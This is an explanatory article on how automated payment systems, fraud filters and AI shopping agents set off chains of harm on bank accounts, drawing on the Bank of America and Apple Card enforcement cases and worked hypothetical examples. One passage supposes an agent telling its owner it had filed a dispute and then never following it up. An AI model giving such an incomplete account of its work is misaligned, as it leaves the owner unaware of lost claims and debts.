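# Cascading failures among automated financial agents and the safeguards that interrupt them

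## Automated systems that act on a bank account

In banking, an automated system is any software that acts on an account without a person deciding each action. Banks use it to approve or refuse card payments and to restrict accounts that a thief may have taken over. Shops and landlords use it to collect money owed to them. Bank customers have long used standing orders, and in 2026 some began to hand their shopping to agents, which are programs that choose their own steps toward a task and carry them out. Agents are usually built on a language model like those behind ChatGPT.

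The programs that act on a bank account have different owners, but they act on the same balance, so the output of one can cause another to act. For example, if a fraud detector blocks a rent payment, the landlord's billing software may add a late fee. Such an output is a trigger, and a series of triggers that starts with a mistake can leave a customer with a frozen account or a debt. The best-documented cases involve rule-based software from 2020 to 2022. Evidence on language-model agents comes mostly from 2026 simulations and benchmarks, which show more about how agents behave in tests than about what they have done to real accounts.

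### One card purchase, from approval to chargeback

Suppose a customer buys a $60 kettle online with a debit card. On the Visa and Mastercard networks, this purchase involves four parties: the customer, the merchant, the merchant's bank and the customer's bank, which issued the card. *Merchant Processing* (2014), published by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, describes this arrangement. The card network connects the two banks and sets rules that bind them both.

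The purchase begins with authorisation. According to Bank of America's explanation for business clients, the merchant's payment processor passes the request to the card network, which contacts the customer's bank, and the bank confirms or denies that the account can cover the purchase. The reply usually reaches the merchant within seconds. Authorisation is also meant to stop the use of stolen cards, as OCC guidance stated in 1992, and the customer's bank runs its fraud detector during this step.

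The customer's bank has typically set $60 aside, so the customer can no longer spend it, but no money has moved between the banks yet. In the next step, settlement, the merchant sends the day's approved sales to its own bank in a batch, and that bank collects the money from the customer's bank. The merchant typically has the money about 24 hours later.

Some days afterwards the customer reads the statement, does not recognise the kettle and tells the bank. This report is called a dispute, or a notice of error in US law on electronic transfers. The bank must investigate it under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. If the investigation takes more than 10 business days, the bank must generally return the money in the meantime, according to *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, an article in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook. The bank may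 take back this money, called provisional credit, if it finds no error. A separate regulation sets different procedures for credit cards.

Meanwhile the customer's bank may try to recover the $60 through a chargeback, which reverses the payment through the card network. *Card Network Processing*, a personal reference page that is no substitute for a network's rulebook, describes the steps. The customer's bank sends the chargeback to the network with a reason code. The network takes the money from the merchant's bank and forwards the claim to it, and the merchant's bank asks the merchant for evidence. To contest the claim, the merchant sends a receipt, proof of delivery or the record of the authorisation. The customer's bank reviews this reply, and if the two sides still disagree, the case can go to the network for arbitration.

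Two procedures can therefore apply to the same $60, each with its own deadlines and often its own software. Regulation E governs what the bank owes its customer, while the network's rules govern what the banks owe each other, so a bank can lose the chargeback and still owe the customer a refund.

Direct debits and instant transfers reverse differently from card payments. In a direct debit, the company that is owed money, such as a landlord or an electricity supplier, tells its bank to collect from the customer's account under a permission the customer gave earlier. The customer's bank can return the request unpaid if the account is short or frozen, and it can also return a completed debit if the customer never gave permission. In an instant transfer, the customer's bank sends the money, and the recipient can spend it seconds later. The Clearing House, a company that large banks own, introduced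 such a service in the United States in 2017, and the Federal Reserve followed in 2023, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*. These transfers are final, so the sender's bank can ask for the money back but cannot take it through a chargeback. Regulation E still protects a consumer whose transfer was unauthorised, so the bank may have to pay the refund itself. Safeguards work best if they catch a mistaken instant transfer before it is sent, whereas a mistaken card payment can still be undone in the days that follow.

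### How a fraud score becomes an action

A fraud detector uses the details of a payment (the amount, merchant, device, time, and account history) to compute a score, which is higher the more the payment resembles earlier fraud. The score affects the account only through rules set by bank staff, who choose thresholds and assign an action to each range. For example, a bank might approve payments that score below 0.70, text the customer to confirm those between 0.70 and 0.95, and refuse those above 0.95 and restrict the account. The restriction can be narrow, such as an item-level hold on one suspect deposit, or a freeze, which stops the owner from using any of the money.

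How severely a system should act on a fraud alert depends on how often its alerts are right, which is less often than most people expect. Suppose 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, and the detector catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate payments. It would flag 900 fraudulent payments and 4,995 legitimate ones, so about 15% of its alerts would be right.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
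|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,995 | 5,895 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 994,005 | 994,105 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,895 alerts are right, or about 15%. The other 4,995 are false positives: legitimate payments that the detector flagged as fraud. The cause is the base rate, the share of all payments that are fraudulent. Legitimate payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more alerts than all the fraud put together. If *p* is the base rate, *d* the share of fraud that the detector catches and *f* the share of legitimate payments that it flags, then the share of alerts that are right is

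*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Under this formula, lowering *f* improves the accuracy of alerts more than catching more fraud does. With the same *f*, a detector that caught every fraud would be right in 17% of its alerts, hardly better than before. Halving *f* to 0.25% instead would raise the figure to about 26%. For half of all alerts to be right, *f* would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one flagged payment in every 1,100 legitimate ones.

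The detector is still useful. A flagged payment in the example is about 150 times as likely to be fraudulent as a payment picked at random, which is enough to justify sending a text message. It does not justify freezing an account without a further check, because the bank would lock out more than five honest payers for each fraud it stopped.

The share *f* also varies from one kind of payment to another, and it may be worse for agents' purchases than for most. Merchants spent years tuning their defences to keep automated buyers out. Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access* describes a test around Black Friday 2026 in which the advertising group Dentsu gave a credit card to two agents, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dot. Over 22 orders, the bank flagged four transactions as possible fraud. All four were part of the test, and Dentsu's staff had to clear each by hand.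 One week of shopping is too small a sample to estimate a rate, but OpenAI also warns that fraud systems may flag agents' legitimate purchases, leading to refusals or cancellations, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026).

### Fixed rules, statistical models and agents

The simplest automated system is a fixed rule, in which a person specifies a condition and an action, such as refusing the third card payment above $500 within an hour. Anyone with access to the rule can work out what it will do. A statistical model, such as the fraud detector above, derives its weights from past payments that the bank has labelled fraudulent or legitimate. Its output is harder to explain, but it is only a number, which a fixed rule usually turns into an action.

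*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines language-model agents by a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts through the tools it has, observes the result and repeats. The language model produces the plan, and the software around it, which the paper calls the harness, turns the plan into actions and feeds back the results. The harness can also make the agent wait for approval at chosen points. Rule-based automation can run in a similar loop, but Reid and colleagues distinguish language-model agents by their ability to attempt almost any task. The faults they list include inventing answers, losing track of long tasks and being sensitive to small changes in the wording of an instruction. When a payment is refused, a fixed rule does what its author specified, but an agent may try another card or another shop. If it makes several such attempts,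 the next fraud detector in the chain can flag them as a thief testing stolen card numbers.

Banks use rules and models to score payments, restrict accounts and sort disputes. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 75% of UK financial firms already used some form of AI. Of the reported uses, 55% involved some automated decision-making, though few were fully autonomous. Merchants have billing rules that retry failed payments, fraud models often bought from specialists such as Forter or Riskified, and tools that assemble evidence against chargebacks. Customers use automatic bill payments, apps that file disputes and, most recently, shopping agents.

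A program's sophistication is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Gong defines agent finance by the power to create or discharge an obligation, so a short script with authority over a wallet can qualify, while a fluent customer-service bot that cannot move money does not. Anyone listing the systems that touch an account can use the same test.

The newest of these, the customer's agent, often still needs a person's approval to act. In ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 for some US subscribers, the user reviews the items, the total and the card before every purchase and approves it with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. That approval is a human checkpoint, where an action waits for the decision of a person who can refuse it. Approving each purchase may not stay compulsory, as The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that OpenAI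 expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category or time.

By late 2026, agents could pay at many ordinary online shops but rarely did, and banks were still divided over whether to let them. The newest figures date from 3 December. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) relays a New York Times report that agents placed about $20 million of orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday through Link, the payment company Stripe's digital wallet. Over the same period a year earlier, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds. *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (iProUP, 2026) notes that Link carries only part of Stripe's agent payments, so Stripe's total was higher. *美国黑五消费* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, puts agents at 0.4% of online transactions and 0.2% of their value. Huxiu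 credits these percentages to Forter, while iProUP credits them to the consultancy Bain. Huxiu also gives an average agent order of about $217, against $98 for other shoppers, but that difference would make the agents' share of value larger than their share of transactions. The numbers probably come from different samples and are accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

Agents also bought the wrong things. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a trial in which Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase or suggestion that suited the shopper. Banks may be unsympathetic to customers who dispute such purchases, because some plan to treat letting an agent use a card like lending the card to a relative or friend, according to a Wall Street Journal article that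 Mint carried in November 2026.

### What counts as a cascade

A cascade is a chain of triggers in which one error leads to further harmful actions with no person deciding in between. The chain must start from an error, such as a false positive or a duplicate payment. That error must cause at least one more automated action that does harm of its own, and no one with the power to refuse that action must have considered it first. Merely notifying an employee does not break the chain. An employee who approves every alert unread is a harder case, because a person has formally decided but the customer is no better off.

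Suppose an agent buys its owner a $900 laptop on a Friday evening. The bank's detector mistakenly flags the purchase, and a fixed rule freezes the account. On Monday the landlord's direct debit fails, and the landlord's billing software adds a $50 late fee. The flag was the only mistake. The billing software correctly recorded that the rent had not arrived, so a test of that software alone would have found nothing wrong. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. Their warning is about language-model agents, but two fixed rules at two companies can create the same problem.

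A single error stops where it started: a bank wrongly refuses a card at a petrol station, the driver pays with another, and nothing further happens. Deliberate fraud can spread much further, as when a thief uses one stolen card number at five shops, but there a person chose each step. (The bank's automated response to a real fraud can still start a cascade, if it restricts the wrong customer.)

The closest parallel to a cascade among payment systems is a market crash. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, automated selling helped push US share prices down steeply, and most of the loss reversed within minutes. Programs set off other programs through prices, which every trader could see and which affected everyone who held the shares. A cascade among payment systems instead spreads through the records of particular accounts, such as a fraud flag, a returned debit or a negative balance. It is also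 harder to stop, because an exchange can halt trading in a share for everyone, but no company can halt every program that acts on one customer's account when the bank, the merchants and the customer each run their own.

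## How disputes led to frozen accounts and lost claims

In two cases from the early 2020s, the way software handled payment disputes left customers worse off. Bank of America's fraud filter rejected the claims of theft victims and froze their accounts. Apple's dispute form kept tens of thousands of complaints from reaching Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the Apple Card, which had agreed to investigate such complaints.

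The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that enforces consumer finance law, settled with all three companies through consent orders, which are the main source of these details. The companies neither admitted nor denied the findings, so the orders give only the CFPB's account. That account is detailed, with dates, counts, and quotations from the two banks' internal presentations.

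### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid out unemployment benefits for 12 states. The states deposited the money in accounts at the bank, and claimants spent it with prepaid debit cards. National unemployment reached 14.7% in April 2020, and the surge in claims brought a great deal of fraud. The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* describes identity theft against people entitled to benefits, as well as false disputes filed by criminals who had applied for and received benefits and wanted more. Victims and criminals therefore both complained to the bank about payments they said they had not made.

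Until late September 2020, an investigation could include comparing the payment's location with the customer's home or habits, checking cash-machine footage and contacting the customer, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022). After disputes surged over the summer, the bank began running every such dispute through an automated filter on 28 September. If a dispute met any one of three indicators, the bank rejected it without further investigation and froze the account. The CFPB does not name the indicators but describes them in its press release as a simple set of flags, so the filter was probably closer to a fixed rule than to a statistical model.

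The bank had reason to know that the filter was no substitute for an investigation. In an internal presentation that September, it acknowledged that establishing fraud would take a "detailed review of specific accounts", which the volume of disputes made "unmanageable". The table shows what happened to a theft victim whose dispute met an indicator.

| Event | What followed | Who could have stopped it |
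|---|---|---|
| A victim disputes a theft | The filter wrongly flags the dispute and the bank rejects it (the initial error) | An investigator, by checking the payment or calling the customer |
| First trigger: the rejection | The bank freezes the account | Bank staff, by verifying the customer's identity first |
| Second trigger: the freeze | The bank refuses the next benefit payment | In California, state staff, who could also pay by cheque |
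| Third trigger: the missing income | Bills go unpaid, and creditors charge late fees or repossess a car | The creditors' staff |

The rejection and the freeze both happened inside one bank, which could have placed a person at either step. The last row involves other companies, and the CFPB does not say how much of what they did was automatic.

Victims became subject to the filter when they reported a theft. Someone who didn't report one would have lost the stolen money, but this filter wouldn't have cut off their card. According to the OCC's parallel order, quoted by the law firm Orrick (2022), the bank likewise "denied or delayed many consumers' access to unemployment benefits" when they filed or tried to file claims. In California, the letters rejecting these claims referred to fraudulent or suspicious activity involving the account or the dispute, which could describe either a criminal's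 false claim or an account that a thief had just emptied.

Between 28 September 2020 and 8 June 2021, the filter alone decided about 188,000 disputes from people whom the CFPB classes as wrongly denied. The CFPB's order does not include the number of disputes the filter rejected correctly, so readers cannot calculate how often the filter was right. Most of the rejections may have been correct because there was so much real fraud, but that would not reduce the number of victims.

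These victims lost more to a freeze than the disputed payment. They could not use the benefits already in the account, and the bank would not accept new ones. Refusing new deposits protected public money when the account belonged to a criminal, but it left people who had lost their jobs without the income they needed for necessities while they looked for work.

From 4 October to 2 December 2020, the bank rejected claims but failed to freeze the flagged accounts as it had planned. After discovering the problem, it froze them on about 17 December, except those of customers who had a request for reconsideration pending or whose rejection it had already reversed. The delay gave customers time to object before they lost access, but those whom the filter flagged later that winter could object only afterwards.

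In late September or early October 2020, the bank also applied the filter to more than 11,000 disputes that Californians had filed since 1 April and for which it had already issued permanent credits. It decided that no error had occurred and reversed the credits. Until at least December 2021, it corrected a reversal only if the customer asked for reconsideration.

The CFPB called this practice abusive because the customers had no control over when or how the bank would reopen their claims. They had filed nothing new that could have alerted them. The filter's output replaced the result of an earlier investigation. If a rule had sent every such conflict to an investigator, a person would have reviewed the case before the filter could affect the customer's money.

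### Getting back into a frozen account

A mistaken freeze does less damage if the customer learns of it quickly and can have it lifted. In California, the rejection letters did not mention the freeze. From December 2020 the bank sent a second letter several days after the freeze took effect, though some customers never received any notice. Customers who called spent hours a day on the phone, and some were wrongly told that the state had ordered the freeze.

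Until March 2021 the bank generally sent these customers to California's Employment Development Department, the state agency that paid their benefits, to verify their identity again. In July 2020 the agency had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, or nearly 4,800 per employee. In August, before the filter sent it more callers, the agency answered and resolved only 1% of incoming calls. The bank had met agency officials dozens of times over the summer but did not tell them about the filter before switching it on.

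The bank let customers avoid the agency only if they complained of hardship through a legislator, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media, and the complaint reached its executives. So some people at the bank could lift a freeze, but most customers had no way to reach them.

On 18 March 2021 the bank replaced the freeze with a block. A block also stopped every transaction, but the bank released the card once the customer verified their identity with it directly. This made it easier for customers to regain their accounts but didn't change how the chain of failures began. The filter kept rejecting disputes by itself for almost three more months, so a customer who regained the account could still lose the disputed money.

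Customers whose accounts the bank froze went without their benefits for weeks, and some for months. Some paid late fees and interest on other accounts or missed phone and utility bills, and some faced foreclosure, eviction or car repossession. The CFPB does not count these cases or estimate how many customers would have fallen behind anyway at a time of mass unemployment. For anyone with no other income, though, the freeze alone was enough to make them miss their next bill.

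### Penalties, and a trial still to come

A year before the regulators intervened, a federal judge issued an injunction in *Yick v. Bank of America* (2021), a class action by California cardholders. The June 2021 injunction barred the bank from considering the filter's results when it investigated or resolved their disputes. On 8 June, the bank stopped relying solely on the filter, in California and elsewhere.

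On 14 July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million and the OCC fined it another $125 million. The OCC (2022) also found faults in the programme's risk management and internal controls. The CFPB required the bank to refund disputed payments it had wrongly refused to cover and to pay each affected customer a lump sum for the time without access. Customers with larger losses could ask for an individual review. The CFPB expected compensation to reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

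Under the CFPB's order, the bank may not reject a benefit cardholder's dispute, or freeze the account, solely because of an automated filter. It must consider all relevant information, including its own records, and must let Californians try to verify their identity at a branch. It may not send them back to the state agency unless the agency or the law requires it. The bank can still use a filter to sort disputes, but having an employee confirm every flag without reviewing the evidence would not satisfy the order.

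The OCC terminated its order in June 2026 (Reg Report, *OCC bars 2 from banking work; terminates 3 previous orders of enforcement*, 2026). Hill (2026), in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*, called this the end of a key part of the joint action. The termination is weak evidence that the bank's controls now work, because the OCC ends an order when the bank has complied, but also when the remaining terms are outdated or the agency has moved them into a new order (OCC, 2026). The CFPB's order is separate, and the agency's page on the case, *Bank of America, N.A*, showed no notice of termination in June 2026.

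The cardholders' lawsuit has not reached a verdict. In August 2026, federal judge Gonzalo Curiel denied most of the bank's request to decide the case without a trial, according to Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud*. More than 100,000 Californians claim that the bank failed to protect their cards and then wrongly cut off their benefits when they reported thefts. They want triple and punitive damages, according to *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* (2026), by their lawyers at Altshuler Berzon. The ruling lets these claims go to trial without deciding whether they are true.

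In June 2026, the bank asked the court to break up the classes, arguing that new evidence of ongoing benefits fraud made the case unsuitable for a class action (Perera, 2026, *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes*). The argument has some force, since a class of cardholders may include people who were never entitled to benefits. However, it bears more on who deserves compensation than on whether the bank handled disputes properly. Fraud was a good reason to examine disputes closely, but it does not explain why innocent customers had to prove their identity to an agency they could not reach by phone.

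The volume of disputes is a better defence, although the bank partly chose how many staff it had to handle them. Through September 2020, fewer than 300 contract staff took disputes by phone from benefit cardholders across the country. Callers waited nearly two hours on average in May and June, months before the filter was introduced. Californians could not file a dispute online or at a branch. More staff would have cost money and taken time to train. But the bank could have kept the filter and let customers verify their identity directly, as it did from March 2021.

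### Apple's second form

Bank of America could respond to a dispute by rejecting the claim and freezing the account. Tens of thousands of Apple Card disputes got no response because they never reached the card's issuing bank.

Apple and Goldman Sachs agreed in December 2017 to offer a credit card together. Goldman would lend the money and investigate disputes, while Apple would design the software customers used, including the button for disputing a payment. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against Apple describes the original dispute procedure. The customer selected a payment in the Wallet app, pressed "Report an Issue" and chose a type of problem. The phone then opened the Messages app with a prewritten text, and sending it connected the customer to Goldman.

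On 25 June 2020, Apple began sending customers who reported certain types of problem a link to a second form, with a message that "a little more information" was necessary. If the customer did not complete this form, Apple did not send the dispute to Goldman, and neither company followed up with the customer or investigated. This continued until at least 31 July 2021.

The customers had good reason to think they had already filed a dispute. The card agreement said they could contact Goldman through Messages, so the first message could qualify as a billing error notice, the credit-card equivalent of a notice of error. Neither company made clear that the claim would not proceed without the second form.

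Some customers waited a long time for a credit. Goldman also reported some of them to credit bureaus over disputed amounts that neither company had reviewed, which may have damaged their credit records. The CFPB does not say whether software or staff sent these reports. If software did, the case meets the definition of a cascade, although an undelivered message is an unusual trigger. Without the dispute on file, Goldman's records would show only that the customer had not paid.

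An Apple employee could have interrupted the chain by contacting customers who left the second form unfinished. A Goldman employee checking an account before reporting it would have been less likely to spot the error, because Apple held the evidence. The most reliable check would have been to compare the number of disputes customers sent through Messages with the number Goldman received, which would have required records from both companies.

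Disputes that did reach Goldman often went wrong as well. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against the bank, Goldman's board heard in a presentation on 16 August 2019, four days before the card's launch, that there were no significant obstacles but that the disputes system was "not fully ready". Goldman had a reason to hurry because, under the contract, Apple could seek $25 million for each 90-day delay the bank caused.

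Goldman failed to send an acknowledgement or a decision on time for about 167,000 billing disputes, and it missed both deadlines for about 124,000 of these. It also sent credit bureaus hundreds of adverse reports about disputed amounts before resolving the disputes, and it held customers liable in tens of thousands of cases of alleged unauthorised use without a reasonable investigation. The CFPB blames Goldman's technology, internal processes and staff, so these figures do not measure the harm from automation alone.

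Apple paid a $25 million penalty. According to the CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*, the order against the bank required a $45 million penalty and $19.8 million in compensation. Both orders also covered misleading claims about interest-free instalments for Apple devices, so these sums do not reflect the lost disputes alone.

The order against Apple required it to pass on every dispute that a customer submitted through Messages and to test any material change to how it handled them. Goldman has to run similar tests. If it fails to acknowledge a billing dispute on time, it must also credit the customer with the full disputed amount and any related charges, so the bank bears the cost of a missed deadline instead of the customer. This rule offers little protection, however, when a dispute never reaches Goldman and no one there knows a deadline exists.

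The CFPB terminated Apple's order on 22 September 2025, less than a year after it took effect, and waived any alleged non-compliance. In July 2026, the CFPB's page on Goldman's order showed no notice of termination or waiver.

### From fixed rules to agents

Both cases involved fixed procedures that people had chosen. Managers at Bank of America decided that a flag was enough to reject a claim, and Apple designed a form that did not warn customers if they left it unfinished. A more accurate filter would have harmed fewer people, but those it did harm would have had the same trouble getting back into their accounts. The cases are good evidence of how a bank's procedures can turn a small error into a large loss. They are only indirect evidence about language-model agents, and they do not show agents with different owners triggering one another.

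Some of the steps would be the same if an agent filed the dispute for its owner. The bank could still run the claim through a filter, reject it and freeze the account. The owner might then have to defend a claim they had never read, or learn of the dispute only when a card stopped working.

Agents could also recreate the conditions that led Bank of America to adopt its filter. They make disputes easier to file, so disputes could rise without any increase in theft. A bank that could not hire investigators fast enough would have the same reason to automate its rejections. This is conjecture, and agents might have the opposite effect if they sped up investigations by attaching good evidence to each claim.

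In the Apple case, too, an agent might help or do harm. It might complete a second form that a busy person ignored, or it might send the first message, tell its owner that it had filed the dispute and never return to the conversation. Reid and colleagues list losing track of long tasks as one of agents' faults, and Apple's procedure would have given the owner no sign of the mistake.

The numbers from these cases do not apply to agents. Bank of America's filter ran during an exceptional surge in fraud and unemployment, on accounts that many people depended on for their income. It also applied the same three indicators to every dispute, which makes it easier to identify the customers it harmed. An agent can respond differently to two descriptions of the same theft, so a company would need a record of each decision to identify those customers. Agents may also try again after each refusal, but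 the CFPB's two accounts describe only chains that led from a dispute to a loss, without repeated attempts by software.

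## How a freeze, a reversed credit or a repeated charge becomes debt

A hypothetical example, with illustrative dates and amounts, shows what a freeze like those at Bank of America can cost one customer and how debt can arise without a freeze.

On Monday 1 March 2027 the account holds $1,800, and its owner asks a shopping agent to buy a $200 coat. The shop's confirmation is slow to arrive, so the agent orders again, and the shop charges for two coats, leaving $1,400. The landlord will collect $1,000 in rent by direct debit on 3 March, and a lender will collect a $300 car payment on 5 March. The account can cover both with $100 to spare.

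### A freeze on an account with enough money

Suppose the bank's fraud detector mistakes the second order for a thief's, and a fixed rule freezes the account.

| Date | Event | Balance | Bills and fees owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The agent buys the coat twice | $1,400 | $0 |
| 2 March | The bank freezes the account | $1,400 | $0 |
| 3 March | The rent debit fails, and the landlord charges a $35 returned-payment fee | $1,400 | $1,035 |
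| 5 March | The car loan debit fails, and the lender charges a $35 returned-payment fee | $1,400 | $1,370 |
| 8 March | The landlord adds a $50 late fee | $1,400 | $1,420 |
| 15 March | The lender adds a $25 late fee | $1,400 | $1,445 |

By 15 March the owner has $1,400 and owes $1,445, including $145 in fees. The fees have turned a $100 surplus into a $45 shortfall, even though the account held enough money for both bills throughout.

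In this example, the landlord and the lender charge the $35 fees. *The $12 Billion Overdraft Trap* (Saunders and Sanchez-Adams, 2026), a report from the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, warns that when a person's payment bounces, the company they were trying to pay will probably charge them such a fee. Some banks also charge a nonsufficient funds (NSF) fee. Here the funds were sufficient, so an NSF fee would be a second mistake by the bank.

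Correcting the first mistake does not remove the fees. If the bank lifts the freeze and the shop takes back one coat, the owner has $1,600, pays the $1,445 and keeps $155. Without the freeze, the same refund would have left $300.

The cost of the freeze also depends on when in the month it falls. The owner loses nothing if the bank lifts it on the evening of 2 March, and only the landlord's $35 charge if the bank lifts it on 4 March, because the owner can still pay the rent by hand before the late fee applies. A two-day freeze at the start of the month can therefore cost more than a week-long freeze in the middle, and a bank that tracks only the average length of its freezes will not see this difference.

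US dispute rules do little to help the owner recover the $145. Regulation E and its official commentary, in the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, require a bank that finds an error to refund any fees the bank itself charged because of it. This requirement doesn't cover the landlord's and lender's fees. The regulation also doesn't list a freeze as an error, so the owner may have to ask each company for its fee back.

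### A credit that the bank takes back

If the bank does not freeze the account, both bills go through. A week after the purchase, the owner notices the second coat and disputes the charge.

| Date | Event | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | The landlord and the lender have collected their payments | $100 |
| 8 March | The owner disputes one $200 charge | $100 |
| 22 March | The bank, still investigating, gives a $200 provisional credit | $300 |
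| 1 April | The agent spends $250 on household goods | $50 |
| 19 April | The bank finds no error and takes back the $200 | −$150 |

The bank could reach this decision in good faith. The shop can show that it received two orders and delivered two coats, one for each charge. It is harder to settle whether the owner authorised the second order, but the bank may decide that the owner did if it treats an agent like a relative who has borrowed the card.

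The agent broke no rule on 1 April, because Regulation E requires the bank to give the customer full use of a provisional credit during the investigation. But only $100 of the $300 was certain to stay, and an agent that reads a single balance cannot tell that the other $200 is provisional. The bank would need to mark the $200 as provisional, and the agent would need an instruction to leave marked money alone.

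An employee may well decide the dispute, so by the strict definition the chain stops being a cascade at that point. But the employee is deciding whether the shop charged correctly, and may never check how the reversal will affect the balance.

Unlike the $145 in fees, this debt paid for goods. The owner still has the household goods and may be able to return the second coat to the shop. The $150 becomes a lasting loss only if the owner cannot find the money before the next bills arrive.

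### The timetable for a US dispute

How long the $200 stays provisional depends on the deadlines in section 1005.11.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The customer reports the error | 60 days after the bank sends the first statement that shows it |
| The bank decides without giving provisional credit | 10 business days after receiving the report |
| The bank decides after giving provisional credit within those 10 business days | 45 calendar days after receiving the report, or 90 in some cases |
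| The bank tells the customer about a provisional credit | Two business days after giving it |
| The bank corrects an error it has found | One business day after finding it |
| The bank reports its result | Three business days after finishing |

The 90-day limit applies to debit card purchases at a point of sale, payments that began outside the United States and payments within 30 days of the first deposit to a new account. For these new accounts, the bank also has 20 business days instead of 10. The commentary counts mail and telephone orders as point-of-sale purchases, so online orders presumably qualify too.

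The owner reported the second coat on 8 March, so the bank had until 22 March to decide or give a credit. If it gave the credit, it could investigate until 22 April under the 45-day limit or 6 June under the 90-day limit. Under the 90-day limit, the $200 would stay in the account for almost 11 weeks. The extra time may help an investigator get records from a slow merchant, but it also gives the owner or the agent longer to spend money that the bank may reclaim.

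Some banks miss the first deadline. Consumer Compliance Outlook reports that examiners have found banks investigating for more than 10 business days without giving provisional credit, or giving it late. The CFPB found the same fault in some disputes that Californians filed with Bank of America. These customers go without the disputed money for longer, so more of their bill payments can fail.

A provisional credit can leave a customer short of money even when it arrives on time. The credit must include interest if the account earns it, but the regulation treats fees differently, as ABA Banking Journal (2025) points out. Under the commentary, a bank must refund the fees an error caused once it has established the error. A customer overdrawn by a wrong charge could get the charge back within two weeks but wait months for a refund of the overdraft fee.

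### Five days of protection after a reversal

When a bank takes back a provisional credit, section 1005.11(d)(2) requires it to tell the customer the date and amount. For five business days after that notice, the bank must also honour cheques and preauthorised transfers, such as a monthly direct debit, without charging an overdraft fee on them.

The bank must honour only the payments it would have made if the credit had stayed. In the example, the bank takes back the $200 and notifies the owner on 19 April, so the protection lasts until 26 April. If a $40 phone bill arrives by direct debit on 21 April, the bank must pay it, because the account would have held $50 with the credit. The balance falls to −$190, and the bank charges no fee. A $60 bill would have exceeded the $50, so the bank can return it unless the bank would normally have covered the shortfall.

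The rule therefore prevents a reversal from immediately causing a series of returned bill payments. It does not cancel the $150 or cover one-off card purchases, which are most of a shopping agent's purchases. If the account is still overdrawn after the five days, the bank may charge whatever its overdraft plan allows.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors* also allows a bank to give the notice first and take the money five business days later. This works better for an account with an agent. If the owner heard on 12 April that $200 would leave on 19 April, they would have a week to find $150 and tell the agent to stop buying things. Either method works only if the notice reaches a person or program that will act on it.

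The European Union gives banks much less time. Under Article 73 of its second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them to the national authority in writing. The bank must also restore the account to the state it would have been in without the payment, which should undo the bank's own charges.

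If the second coat counted as unauthorised, a European owner who complained on 8 March would have the money on 9 March instead of 22 March. That would remove most of the period in which a bill payment could fail for lack of $200. But Article 73 has nothing like the five-day protection, so a European customer whose bank later reclaimed a refund would depend on national law and the terms of the account. The directive also doesn't settle the hardest question, which is whether the owner authorised whatever the agent bought. A bank could argue in Europe too that the owner had.

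### Three fees for one unpaid subscription

On 27 April, the day after the protection ends, the account is still at −$150 when a streaming service tries to collect $20 by direct debit. The bank returns the debit unpaid and charges a $35 NSF fee. The service's billing software presents the same debit again on 30 April and on 4 May, and the bank charges $35 each time. The three fees total $105 and bring the balance to −$255, and the owner still owes the service $20.

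A company can usually attempt the same direct debit at most three times. US direct debits pass through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), and the rules of its governing body, Nacha, let a company resubmit a returned debit twice, as Saunders and Sanchez-Adams explain. They add that banks can refuse card payments instantly and almost never charge insufficient-funds (NSF) fees on them. If the service had charged the owner's debit card, three refusals would probably have cost nothing.

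These fees are becoming less common. In a survey of 245 institutions in June 2025, Bankrate's *ATM Fees Hit Record High for Third Consecutive Year* (2025) found that 61% of banks still charged NSF fees, a record low, and that the average fee was $16.82. At that price, three returned payments cost about $50. The average may include banks that charge nothing, in which case the others charge about $28 per returned payment, or about $83 for three.

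Saunders and Sanchez-Adams report that none of the 20 largest consumer banks charges NSF fees. This is compatible with Bankrate's 61%, because Bankrate counts small and very large banks equally. The share of customers who could face the $105 must be well below 61%, and most of those customers probably bank with smaller institutions.

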